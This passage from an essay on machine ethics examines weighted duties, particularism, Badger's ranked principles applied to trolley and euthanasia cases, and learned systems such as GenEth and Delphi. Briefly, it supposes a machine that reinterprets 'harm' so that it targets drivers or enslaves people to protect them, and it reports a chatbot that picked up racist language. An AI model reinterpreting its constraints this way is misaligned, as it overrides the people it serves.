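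A ranking cannot express that last judgement, but weights can. Let the weight on fidelity be w, a number between 0 and 1, and let the weight on benefit be 1 − w. The totals for the appointment case are:

- Keep the appointment: 2w
- Stop and help: −4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 13w
- Phone and arrive late: −w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 6w

Stopping has the highest total when w is below 4/7 (about 0.57), phoning when w is between 4/7 and 5/8 (0.625), and keeping the appointment when w is above 5/8. With w at 0.7, you should keep the appointment. But if the accident were worse and stopping scored 15 for benefit instead of 9, stopping would have the highest total with the same weights, as Ross would want.

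The choice of weights decides the moral question. Three people who agree about the accident, the promise and all six scores will get three different answers if they set w at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. It is hard to think of a reason for choosing 0.6 over 0.65, apart from liking the answer. A user who wanted to phone could adjust the weight until the program gave that answer, and the result would still look like a calculation.

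Weights also need a common scale. Suppose the builders decide they have exaggerated the benefits and halve all the benefit scores, so that stopping scores 4.5 and phoning 2.5. With equal weights, the original scores favoured stopping, but the new ones favour keeping the appointment. Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because somebody must first decide how much good equals one point of fidelity. Halving the benefit scores would not change the result of either ranking.

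Anderson and colleagues ran into a related problem when they built a program to advise doctors whose patients refuse treatment. They scored each action from −2 to 2 on preventing harm, benefiting the patient and respecting the patient's autonomy, in that order. In one case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and 2, while trying again to persuade him scores 2, 2 and −1. Their experts chose to accept. In another case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he does not have cancer. Accepting scores −1, −1 and 1, while trying again scores 1, 1 and −1. Here the experts chose to try again.

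No positive weights for harm (H), benefit (B) and autonomy (A) give both answers. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires 3A to be greater than 4(H + B), so A must be more than H + B. Trying again with the cancer patient requires A to be less than H + B. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes the adviser as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum, but the adviser's makers had rejected simple weights as not expressive enough and had the program learn a rule from examples instead.

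If the scale were changed so that accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 4 instead of 2, weights of 1, 1 and 1.8 would give the experts' answers in both cases. But in making that change, the builders would be deciding that an informed refusal matters much more than a confused one. People are less likely to look for such a moral judgement in the scores than in the weights.

Even with a good scale, a weighted sum can miss a reasonable compromise. If phoning scored 4 for benefit rather than 5, it would not come first at any value of w, because it would beat stopping only when w was above 5/8 and beat keeping the appointment only when w was below 4/7. A sensible person might still prefer to phone, because it does a fair amount of good and only makes you late. To allow for this, the program would need a more complicated rule than a weighted sum, such as one with an extra penalty for doing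 very badly on any one duty.

Ross never proposed numerical weights. He thought goodness comes in definite amounts, but he did not think anyone could measure them exactly. He also denied that any principle leads from the prima facie duties to an overall verdict. He compared moral judgement to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others; nobody deduces how beautiful it is on the whole from its parts. In a moral conflict, he thought, you study the situation until you form a considered opinion that one duty is more pressing than the others, and you may be wrong.

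Rawls called this kind of theory "half a conception", because it lists principles without explaining how to weigh them. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, illustrate the problem with someone who has promised to clear his parents' gutters today. A friend rings to say that her car has broken down, and reminds him that he owes her a favour. He has a duty of fidelity to his parents and a duty of gratitude to his friend, and he could do some good for either. Anderson and Anderson worry that people in this position may have no clear intuition, or may stress whichever duty suits their own interests.

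That is a serious objection to relying on intuition. But Anderson and colleagues go too far in saying that Ross's theory can become inconsistent because one duty may make an action right while another makes it wrong. The duties make the action only prima facie right and prima facie wrong, which is no more contradictory than a job having good pay and long hours. The theory is incomplete as a set of instructions, because it does not determine the final verdict.

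Ross replied that his rivals have the same difficulty. If knowledge and pleasure are both good, someone who wants to produce the most good also has to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of the other, and has only an opinion to go on. This is a fair reply to G. E. Moore, who thought several different things were good. It works less well against Bentham, who counted only pleasure. But Ross also thought nobody could readily apply Bentham's test, because actions have too many effects.

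Ross also noticed that when you break the appointment to help the victims, you still have a prima facie duty to your friend, which a sum leaves out. That duty explains why you feel some compunction and why you should make it up to your friend afterwards. A program that printed only the winning option would lose this information, but the builders could easily have it print the overridden duties too.

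### Judgement without fixed principles

Aristotle, whose work Ross studied and translated, expected even less from general rules. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people have to consider what suits the occasion, as they do in medicine and navigation. He compares good judgement in exceptional cases to a lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. He calls the ability to judge well practical wisdom and thinks it takes experience, so a young person can be a good mathematician but not practically wise.

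A program based on this view would need a very full description of the situation and a wise person to judge it. Badger finds the view circular because it identifies good people by their right actions, then explains their knowledge of what is right by their goodness. He also complains that modern followers of Aristotle tend to identify virtue by the values of particular societies. In the same article, he admits that he had little desire to wait for wisdom and may have treated philosophy as a short cut.

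Aristotle's defenders can avoid circularity by defining the virtues without mentioning right action. The New Zealand philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, for example, defines them as the character traits a person needs to live well. But people also disagree about what living well involves. The builders would have to settle that, or at least choose whose judgement to trust, before they could program anything.

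The philosopher John McDowell gave a modern argument for Aristotle's position in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He held that however carefully you wrote down a good person's outlook as a set of rules, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein to question the common assumption that someone who judges consistently must be following a rule that we could state. A pupil who has learned to add two may, after reaching 1,000, write 1,004, 1,008 and sincerely believe he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both his rule and ours, and stating the rule again will not help if he misunderstands the statement too. McDowell concluded that even in arithmetic, agreement depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way.

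This shows that judgement can be rational without a rule that anyone could write down, but not that ethics has no such rule. McDowell's own example was adding two, and computers can be programmed to do that correctly beyond 1,000. The claim that a moral code will always handle some cases badly needs evidence from the cases themselves.

Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, tried to supply it. His view, moral particularism, is that moral judgement does not depend on having moral principles. He argued that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one situation may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I discover that you stole it from the library, Dancy thinks I have no reason at all to return it to you, not even one that the library's claim outweighs.

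If he is right, a fixed weight on each duty will not work. Suppose a rich miser pretends to be poor and you promise him $100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ross thought this promise was void, because the miser had broken the agreement to tell the truth that is implied in any conversation. A program that scored every broken promise at −4 for fidelity would get this case wrong, because the score here should be 0.

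Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, reply that the program could build exceptions into its principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can include the conditions under which a reason no longer counts. For example, the program's rule could be that a promise counts unless the other person obtained it by fraud. Dancy's cases show that simple principles have exceptions, but not that nobody could write the exceptions down.

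Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith also argued, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), that if right actions had no pattern in common, it would be hard to explain how people learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Dancy replied that people might learn to recognise right actions, as they recognise a face, without a principle they could state. A computer could also learn from examples in this way, but its builders would then have no list of principles for people to debate.

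The generalists' reply is more convincing as a point about what is possible than as a plan for building the program. Suppose you promise to fit a new string to a friend's violin by four o'clock, and at three your friend becomes too ill ever to play again. Ross said that we need common sense to interpret the promise, and most people would agree that you no longer have to fit the string. But the builders would have to write down that common sense, and nobody knows how long the list of exceptions would be. Until the list was complete, the program would treat some void promises as binding, and its output would not show which ones.

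The philosopher Brad Hooker defended principles in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* (2000) by arguing that people need to know what to expect from each other. If your friend decides each time whether a promise matters, you have less reason to rely on their promises. The same applies to a machine that advises millions of people. When its judgement changes from one case to another, they cannot easily tell whether it has responded to a real difference or been inconsistent.

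Paul Mealing's objection in Philosophy Now would apply to a machine whose principles took any of these forms. He thinks moral action comes from the ability to put yourself in someone else's position, and that people who lose this ability treat others as less than human. He writes that most people follow the norms they grew up with but can get beyond them by imagining another person's situation, which reading fiction helps them do.

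Empathy can motivate people to act and help them understand how others feel. A machine that only gives answers needs no motivation. It does need information about feelings, but JEREMY gets this from users, who have to imagine how an action would affect each person. A robot that collected its own information would need other abilities. Wallach mentions reading facial expressions and allowing for other people's different beliefs and desires. A robot may not have to feel anything to do this, so Mealing has not shown that a morality machine is a contradiction in terms.

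But if the program relies on its users' empathy, it also takes in their biases. You know the friend who is waiting for you and may never have met the people in the road. If that leads you to exaggerate your friend's disappointment and underestimate the strangers' injuries, the program can give you the wrong answer even if it ranks or weighs the principles correctly.

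## Badger's three principles applied to hard cases

Badger's first principle is to respect autonomous beings' large-scale concepts of the good, the second is to minimise suffering, and the third is to promote the autonomy of potentially autonomous beings.

The first principle requires people not to interfere, so a program uses it to rule out options. The other two require people to act. The second ranks the remaining options by how much suffering they involve, and the third matters only if there is a tie.

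Badger added "large-scale" so that this filter would leave some cases to the lower principles. He sorted choices into large ones, such as refusing to let well-meaning doctors end your life, medium ones, such as wearing a seat belt, and trivial ones, such as painting your living room orange. He thinks nobody should interfere with the large or trivial choices, but no principle on his list protects the trivial ones. If the orange walls upset the neighbours more than repainting would upset the owner, the second principle favours making the owner repaint.

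### Adults who can decide for themselves

The principles work best in the case of the dying man whose family asks for a secret lethal injection. Whether to go on living is about as large-scale as a choice can be, and he is able to make it, so the first principle rules out the injection. The second principle then applies only to the remaining options, such as better pain relief, and the third is not relevant. The doctors should therefore refuse the family's request. If the first two principles were swapped, the program would choose the injection, which is why Badger puts them in this order.

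But the man does not know that he is dying, and the doctors must also decide whether to tell him. He is terrified of death, so the second principle favours keeping quiet. If the first principle only forbids interference, it may allow this. *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (Simkulet, 2013) argues that deliberately withholding information people need to decide how to live violates their autonomy. On that reading, the doctors have to tell him. The program cannot answer until somebody decides whether withholding the truth counts as interference.

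With seat belts, the first principle removes no options, and the second favours the law because it prevents injuries and deaths, so the program never reaches the third. Hang-gliding is also dangerous, but Badger says people take it up freely and deliberately to enrich their lives. The first principle therefore removes a ban as an option before the program counts any injuries.

This makes the verdict depend on who decides what is large-scale. A helmet law can be a minor nuisance to one motorcyclist and a serious matter to another, and British law exempts Sikhs who wear turbans. If the program lets each person decide, a driver can escape the seat-belt law by claiming that driving without one gives his life meaning. If officials decide, the state determines what makes a life meaningful, which the first principle was supposed to prevent. Taxes raise the same difficulty. Badger thinks they leave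 the meaning of a life intact unless they destroy the incentive to work, and he expects people to keep arguing about where that point is.

### Children

Badger also considers a child with an incurable, agonising illness that palliative care has failed to relieve. The doctors think active euthanasia would be kindest, but the parents oppose it because of their deepest beliefs. The program must first determine whether the child is autonomous, which Badger says depends on age and mental ability, among other things. If the child is not autonomous, the first principle protects only the parents' choices about their own lives. Badger denies that the parents' concept of the good can "spread" to the child, because parents could then refuse their child a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds.

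The first principle therefore rules out none of the options, and the second favours euthanasia, which ends suffering more effectively than withdrawing treatment. The third ranks too low to change this. Badger accepts the verdict, although he knows many people will find it disturbing.

The answer changes completely if the child counts as autonomous, but children become autonomous gradually. A nine-year-old may understand death well enough to have a view about dying but still be unable to weigh up a treatment, so the program needs either a cutoff or somebody to assess each child.

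Badger limits his conclusion to hopeless suffering, but his principles contain no such limit. Suppose a four-year-old has a painful condition that will last for years, but she could still grow up to live a life of her own. The second principle covers her pain, and the third covers her future autonomy. If her death would cause less suffering than her survival, the program recommends killing her. Her family's grief might add enough suffering to prevent that result, but an orphan may have nobody to grieve for her.

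In his 2011 trolley article, Badger asks whether an officer may torture a terrorist's five-year-old child to find a bomb that threatens hundreds or thousands of people. He lists this among the things that seem wrong whatever the benefit. But he concedes that small children have no large-scale concept of the good, so his first principle does not protect the child. His second principle favours torture if it would work. He suggests appealing to a concept of the good that society shares, since no decent person would want to be saved in this way, but admits that this begs the question of what is decent.

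The builders could extend the first principle to anyone who may later become autonomous. This would protect both children, but not people with severe and permanent impairments. Badger acknowledges that, for beings without a concept of the good, only the capacity to suffer counts, which leaves no reason to favour human infants over many animals.

### The trolley, and whether acting is worse than letting happen

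Because nobody has time to consult the workers on the trolley tracks, Badger concludes that their concepts of the good are irrelevant, so the first principle rules out neither option. The second principle favours pulling the lever, because one death involves less suffering than five, and the third has no bearing. In 2011, Badger added that we might regard the lone worker as a hero, because one person is more likely to have volunteered than a whole group.

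Some of Badger's students replied that causing one death is worse than allowing five deaths. Badger calls the distinction between acts and omissions "inherently dubious", partly because withholding food and water from a patient can cause more suffering than ending the patient's life with drugs. His example shows that an omission can have worse consequences than an act, but leaves open whether acting is worse when the consequences are the same.

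Simkulet retells a pair of cases that the American philosopher James Rachels designed to test this. Smith drowns his cousin for an inheritance. Jones sets out to do the same, but finds that his cousin has hit his head in the bath and slipped under the water, so Jones watches him drown. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Simkulet agrees, and challenges anyone who disagrees to find two cases that differ only in whether someone kills or lets die, where one is worse than the other.

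In the first case of a possible pair, a man on a footbridge trips, and his fall will stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. You could catch him, but you let him fall. In the second case he has not tripped, and you push him. Pushing seems worse, though your motive and the number of deaths are the same. Someone who shares Rachels's view could deny that pushing is worse or look for another difference between the cases, but the example makes it risky to generalise from Smith and Jones. Their motives are so bad that a further difference between them may be hard to notice.

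The British philosopher Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem in 1967, relied on a distinction like the students'. She asked why a trolley driver may steer towards one person instead of five, but a surgeon may not kill one patient to supply organs for five others. She answered that the surgeon is choosing between killing one and letting five die, whereas the driver will kill somebody either way.

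The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replied with a case in which the driver is unconscious and a passer-by can reach a switch. As in Badger's version, the passer-by must either kill one person by acting or let five die by doing nothing. Thomson thought it was still permissible to turn the trolley, so killing one could not always be worse than letting five die.

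In 2008, however, Thomson changed her mind. Her new argument, which Shaver (2011) examines in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, adds a third option of turning the trolley onto yourself. She argued that morality does not require that sacrifice, but that if you would not make it, you cannot decently impose it on someone else, so you should let the five die. Shaver replies that even if you are too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five people, you should still blacken someone else's toenail if that would save them, and that doing so would be right even though it would make you a hypocrite.

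Thomson also argued that even someone willing to die would be killing the worker without his consent. Shaver notes that most people know this about the original case and still think five deaths are worse. Her reversal is therefore unconvincing as it stands, but it shows that the students' answer was not a beginner's mistake.

### The students' amendment

The students who would not pull the lever wanted a separate ban on causing suffering, and they rejected Badger's suggestion that the principle of minimising suffering already covered it. If the ban ranks second, the first principle still rules out nothing, but the ban rules out pulling the lever, so the program leaves the trolley on course and five people die.

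Badger then changed the case so that the lone worker's foot is stuck in the rail and he probably cannot free it in time. He knows you could send the trolley his way, and he can position himself so that it cuts off only his foot. The amendment still forbids diverting the trolley, even though five people will die if you don't. Badger suspected that many people who would refuse to kill the man would be less troubled by maiming him.

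The students could change the ban to cover only significant suffering, but then somebody would have to decide whether losing a foot is significant, and if not, whether losing a leg is. Badger thought this judgment would be very difficult for a machine.

His objection also applies to his own list. "Large-scale" is no more precise than "significant", and a program that minimises suffering already has to estimate how bad it is to lose a foot. The students could avoid a fixed threshold by allowing people to cause suffering only when they prevent far more of it. That rule would permit the loss of the foot, but with enough people on the main track it would also permit killing the lone worker.

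Thomson met the same problem with rights. In one of her variations, the passer-by can work the switch only by using the lone worker's nailfile without permission. In another, he has to cross the worker's land. She was not sure that either was allowed, but other people told her it obviously was. She concluded that some rights are more stringent than others and that it is a mistake to look for precision here. She thought it would be enough if the cases in which her concepts are unclear were also the ones in which the right action is unclear. That is a reasonable standard for a philosophical theory, but a machine that has to return one answer needs a definite cutoff.

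Badger also did not apply his own first principle to the trapped man. This man can see you, so you may be able to find out what he wants. If he is a dancer and shouts at you to leave the trolley alone, his foot may be part of what gives his life meaning. The first principle could then rule out diverting the trolley, so following Badger's list could also mean letting five people die to save one man's foot.

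### People nobody can ask

In another of Thomson's cases, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. According to the New Statesman (2025), most people think it right to pull the lever but wrong to push the man. Badger agrees with them in his 2011 article, on the grounds that nobody should be thrown in front of a trolley against their will. His first principle rules out pushing the man, so standing aside is the only option left when the second is applied.

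The program also gives the expected answer in the surgeon case, which JEREMY got wrong. In Thomson's version, a healthy young man comes in for his yearly check-up, and the surgeon asks whether he will give up his organs to save five patients. He says no, so the first principle rules out the operation.

Both answers depend on being able to ask the man who would be killed. Suppose there is no time to speak to the man on the footbridge, or the young man is under anaesthetic for a minor operation and the five patients will die before he wakes. If the workers' wishes are irrelevant because nobody can consult them, these men's wishes are irrelevant too. Badger noticed part of this problem and admitted that his view seemed to permit dropping a comatose man onto the tracks.

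The obvious repair is to treat an unknown wish as a refusal, since most people do not want to die. But that changes the answer about the lever as well:

| Case | Unknown wishes do not count | Unknown wishes count as a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One worker on the side track | Pull the lever | Do not pull |
| Man on the footbridge, no time to ask | Push | Do not push |
| Patient under anaesthetic | Operate | Do not operate |

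Badger wants to pull the lever but would presumably refuse to push or operate. Neither rule gives all three answers, so he needs some difference between the lever and the push other than whether there is time to consult anyone.

Under Simkulet's more careful test, you violate people's autonomy when you make a decision for them that they could make themselves, without their express, tacit or hypothetical consent. Hypothetical consent depends on what the person would have chosen. If a friend leaves the restaurant table before ordering, you respect her autonomy by ordering the expensive dish she would want, even if you think a cheaper one would be more sensible.

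This makes the verdict depend on evidence about the particular person. Simkulet accepts that it would be permissible to push the man on the footbridge if you knew him well and believed he would sacrifice himself if he had time to choose. A program that allowed this would have to trust the pusher's account of the man's character.

Simkulet thinks pulling the lever is different because only the bystander can decide, so the bystander takes no decision away from the worker. But when there is no time to ask the man on the footbridge, he cannot decide either.

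Thomson's 1985 proposal distinguishes the cases without relying on what anyone wants. She thought you may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, provided that your means do not themselves infringe a stringent right. Pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning the trolley would not wrong the worker if it somehow missed him. In the surgeon's case, the threat to the five patients is organ failure, and he does not redirect that to the young man.

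This gives the answer Badger wants in each row of the table. But he would have to add an account of rights to his constitution, and Thomson admitted that she was not clear why this exemption should exist. The builders would adopt it mainly because it fits the verdicts they already prefer.

### Two commitments that collide

Badger's first principle gives precedence to people's large-scale concepts of the good, on the condition that they are not "impacting on others". Suppose a woman dies without leaving instructions, and her son's religion forbids cremation while her daughter's requires it. They have an equal right to decide, and the question matters deeply to both.

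Without the condition, the first principle rules out both burial and cremation. With it, the principle protects neither sibling's commitment, because each commitment affects the other sibling. The second principle then favours whichever sibling would suffer more, which gives both of them a reason to exaggerate. The third principle doesn't apply, so the program has no answer if they would suffer equally.

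The condition also removes protection from choices that Badger surely wants to protect, such as leaving a marriage or joining a strict religious order, because these can hurt other people badly. His view that one person's concept of the good does not apply to another helps with the marriage, since a husband who believes marriage is for life cannot impose that belief on his wife. It does not help with the siblings, who have equal claims over one body. The builders could interpret "impacting" as treating someone unjustly, but the program would then need a theory of justice before it could apply its first principle.

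### A checklist for any constitution

Legal theorists look for similar faults in systems of law. The Argentine legal philosopher Jorge Luis Rodríguez discusses Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin's definition of a normative gap, roughly a case for which a system of rules provides no solution. *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) examines two other problems that Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguished. A gap of knowledge occurs when people know too few of the facts to tell whether a rule covers a case, and a gap of recognition occurs when the rule's terms are too vague to tell. The lone worker's unknown wishes are a gap of knowledge, although Badger treats them as if his principle did not apply.

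Before adopting any constitution, the builders could check it for four kinds of fault:

1. **Gaps.** List every combination of results that the principles can produce. With two options, Badger's first principle can remove either one, both or neither, and each of the other principles can favour either option or neither. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, of which 26 give a single verdict. In nine of the others the first principle removes both options, as it does for the siblings if it has no condition attached. In the last one nothing separates the options, as when a doctor can save only one of two similar patients.
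2. **Contradictions.** Look for cases in which the constitution forbids every option. Simkulet finds one in the doctrine of double effect, which allows people to cause harm as a side effect of a sufficiently great good, but not as a means to it. If omissions count the same as acts, pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong because it uses him as a means. Refusing to push him is also wrong, because saving one man is not a great enough good to excuse five deaths.
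3. **Vague terms.** Give several people the same full description of a case and ask them separately whether a term such as "large-scale" applies. If they agree about the facts but not about the term, whoever applies it is deciding the case.
4. **Verdicts the authors reject.** Have the authors write down in advance which verdicts they could not accept, and let their opponents choose the cases. An unwelcome verdict does not prove that a principle is wrong, and Badger accepted one about the suffering child. But if the authors add an exception to avoid a verdict, they should run all the earlier cases again, because the exception may change those answers too.

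## Learning the principles from examples

Badger's students wrote their principles first and then disliked the verdicts. The builders could instead collect verdicts that people already accept and have a machine find a rule that fits them. Nobody would have to decide beforehand how to weigh autonomy against suffering, because the machine would infer that from the cases.

Anderson and Anderson applied this approach to Ross's prima facie duties. They hoped a machine could use ethicists' verdicts to find a better way than intuition to decide between conflicting duties.

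### The patient who refuses treatment

MedEthEx is a program that advises doctors whose patients refuse treatment. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

One of their cases is a milder version of the antibiotic case, in which the religious patient understands the consequences and risks only minor complications. The scores again run from −2 to 2:

| Action | Respecting autonomy | Preventing harm | Benefiting the patient |
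|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Try again | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Anderson and Anderson say the correct answer is to accept. They took their answers from a discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and believed that medical ethicists generally agree with them.

Only 18 sets of scores are possible. A refusal is either fully autonomous or not, it can lead to no harm, some harm or great harm, and it can lose the patient no benefit, some or a lot (2 × 3 × 3 = 18). Anderson and Anderson gave the program the answers to four of these, and it learned that the doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or lose the patient a lot of benefit. The religious patient's refusal is fully autonomous, so the doctor should accept it. The rule also gave the answers that Anderson and Anderson considered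 correct for the other 14 sets.

The learned rule differs little from a much simpler one. Under the learned rule, the doctor accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals and challenges seven of the other nine, so a rule to challenge every refusal that is not fully autonomous would match 16 of the 18 answers. Four examples were enough because people had already chosen the duties, the scale and the two possible actions. Somebody also has to judge whether each new patient's refusal is fully autonomous, which is often the hardest part.

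The rule is also rather strict. Under it, the doctor should not try even once more to persuade a patient who fully understands that he will die without the antibiotic. Respect for autonomy is a good reason not to force the drug on him, but a weaker reason not to talk to him again.

Anderson and Anderson reused the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medication and contacts a supervisor if a refusal is serious enough. Contacting the supervisor replaces trying again, but it also affects the patient's privacy, which none of the three duties covers.

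### From one dilemma to many

Anderson and Anderson (2014) made the method more general with GenEth, a program that starts without any duties. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, names the features that matter, scores them and enters which action is better. GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that covers all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. Dyoub and colleagues think this technique suits ethics because it needs few examples and produces rules that people can read and correct.

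One of the dilemmas is whether a car should take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist thinks the car should not interfere. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. Not interfering scores 2 points higher on respecting the driver's autonomy and the same on everything else. Swapping the actions gives an incorrect example, in which the supposedly better action scores 2 points lower on autonomy. GenEth starts with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other, and tightens it until it no longer covers the incorrect example. Under the final rule, an action is preferable if it scores at most 1 point lower on autonomy than the alternative.

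In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane for no visible reason, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. Taking over is ahead by 2 on staying in lane but behind by 2 on autonomy, so it fails the first rule. GenEth therefore adds an alternative to the rule: an action is now preferable if it is ahead on staying in lane, or if it is no more than 1 point behind on each duty.

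After six cases, the rule has five alternatives. One ranks an action higher if it does better at staying in lane, and another ranks an action higher if it does better at preventing harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take over and steer back. Taking over does better at staying in lane, and leaving the driver in control does better at preventing harm, so the rule ranks each action above the other. The method only guarantees that a rule is consistent with the cases already entered. GenEth would narrow the alternative about lanes if an ethicist entered this as a seventh case, but someone would have to think of the case first.

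GenEth does detect another kind of contradiction, in which two cases have the same scores but the ethicist wants different answers. The ethicist then has to add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. This can show people exactly what they disagree about, but it also lets ethicists keep any verdict as long as they can name some difference between the cases. Badger had banned case-by-case rewriting to stop his students doing much the same. To prevent this, the builders would have to decide in advance which differences may count.

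Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules by asking five ethicists 28 questions about four kinds of dilemma. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, so the result is weak evidence of how well its rules handle new cases.

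A majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on each of the 28 questions, but they were unanimous on only 17. They disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment. Anderson and Anderson had started with medical ethics partly because they thought ethicists agreed more there than elsewhere.

### Strict, loose or learned meanings

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan objects that counting matches is the wrong test, because a machine could agree with people 99% of the time and still be unacceptable if the remaining 1% included something monstrous. He also thinks easy questions, such as what to do about a bale of hay in the road, account for much of the high score.

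Arvan's main argument is a trilemma about the meanings of words like "harm" and "autonomy", which a machine has to interpret before it can apply any principle. The builders can fix the meanings strictly, let the machine interpret them flexibly, or have it learn them from human behaviour. He thinks all three go wrong.

Strict meanings are too rigid. Arvan imagines two families who are old friends driving side by side on a motorway. The first car brakes, and a distracted driver behind it is about to cause a ten-car pile-up that could kill six people. The first car could prevent this by steering into the second, which would kill three children. Arvan thinks GenEth would almost certainly choose to steer, and that this would horrify many people because it ignores the families' friendship and the distracted driver's negligence. The builders could add exceptions for friendship and negligence, but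 people do not agree on what the exceptions should be.

Arvan's prediction does not follow from GenEth's published rule. If the program counts deaths, steering into the other car does better at preventing harm, but staying put does better at keeping in lane, so under the rule each action is preferable to the other, as in the case of the child. This contradiction is still a serious fault, but it differs from the one Arvan describes.

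If the machine can interpret words flexibly, it may find loopholes. It might decide that distracted drivers have given up their right to safety and start aiming at them to prevent other collisions. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer that must not let people come to harm tries to enslave them to protect them. The builders could forbid that interpretation, but Arvan argues that enslaving people temporarily would be justified if nothing else could prevent a nuclear war that would kill everyone. A strict ban would therefore bring back the first problem.

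A machine that learns from people can copy their failings. Arvan's example is a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and genocidal language from its users in less than a day. This is a good objection to learning from what people do or say online, but a weaker one to Anderson and Anderson's programs, which learn from considered judgments about cases. Someone who lies can still judge correctly that lying is wrong, although considered judgments can also be prejudiced.

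The builders can also use different options for different words. MedEthEx has strict scores and a strict rule, but a person decides whether a refusal is fully autonomous. That person can make mistakes, as judges do when they apply a law, but other people can question the decision.

Arvan proposes a machine that simulates possible futures, much as people imagine them when they worry about regretting a decision, and is meant to stay within the range of interpretations that the moral community has publicly negotiated. If the community has negotiated something terrible, the machine will presumably follow it, which is much like the third problem in his trilemma. The proposal also needs a public negotiation about morality, which Badger's builders have to organise anyway.

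### When the ethicists disagree

Anderson and Anderson expected the objection that ethicists do not agree. They reply that sceptics concentrate on unresolved issues such as abortion and overlook the many questions on which people agree, such as whether slavery is wrong. On this view, a few extreme cases that nobody can settle do not discredit a method that works on the others. The method may even help with the hard cases by showing whether the two sides see different features, score them differently or weigh them differently.

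Anderson and Anderson would not let machines act in a kind of case until ethicists agree about it. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they recommend keeping humans involved in such decisions.

Answering only where ethicists agree suits a robot that reminds people to take their pills, but not Badger's machine, which has to answer everything. The machine would also have to recognise disputed cases. Anderson and Anderson say we can tell which cases are disputed by looking at where ethicists agree, but no ethicist has yet considered a new case. If the program had answered only when all five of their ethicists agreed, it would have left 11 of the 28 questions to people.

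### Predicting what people will say

The builders could also skip duties and scores and have a machine learn directly from descriptions of cases. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* outlines a possible method. Perhaps 1,000 people would each describe 100 moral problems in their own words and judge which action was wrong, then judge 100 problems that others wrote. The machine would look for patterns in 90% of the cases and try to predict people's judgments in the other 10%.

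A program trained on examples of people's moral judgments could predict those judgments without having any principle that people would recognise. It might predict that people will condemn an action but be unable to give their reasons. Even perfect predictions would not show that the judgments were right, since a program trained on the judgments of slave owners could predict their approval of slavery very accurately.

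The best-known attempt at this kind of prediction is Delphi, a language model (a program that learns patterns in text). Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgments. Users could type in an action and get a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". The verdict could change sensibly with the details. For example, Delphi labelled ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but as fine if the friend rang during your working hours.

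People who checked Delphi's answers accepted up to 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a general language model with no special training for the task. Both systems are now far out of date, but the gap showed that a machine could learn a good deal about what people find acceptable by training on a large collection of their judgments.

*Can a Machine Learn Morality?* (The New York Times, 2021) describes a test of Delphi by the psychologist Joseph Austerweil. Delphi answered that he should not kill one person to save another, that he should kill one to save 100, and that he should not kill one to save 101. Hardly anyone holds all three views. Delphi had learned from millions of separate verdicts, and nothing in its design forced its answers to be consistent. GenEth's rule also contradicted itself, but a reader can find the clause responsible and change it.

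Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) criticised the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, arguing that Delphi's makers had collected some people's opinions and turned them into verdicts about what is right. Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype that described people's judgments, and that nobody should use it for advice. They also thought that machines which deal with people need to learn something about human norms, and that teaching machines these norms does not give them moral authority.

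The reply is reasonable, but Delphi's output did not reflect it. Delphi gave moral verdicts such as "It's wrong" when it had evidence only to predict that most of the people surveyed would call the act wrong. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), is clearer about this. It describes Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgments of people in the United States, and acknowledges its biases and limited awareness of other cultures. It also suggests combining learned judgments with explicit principles, so that each can correct the other.

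### Language models as moral advisers

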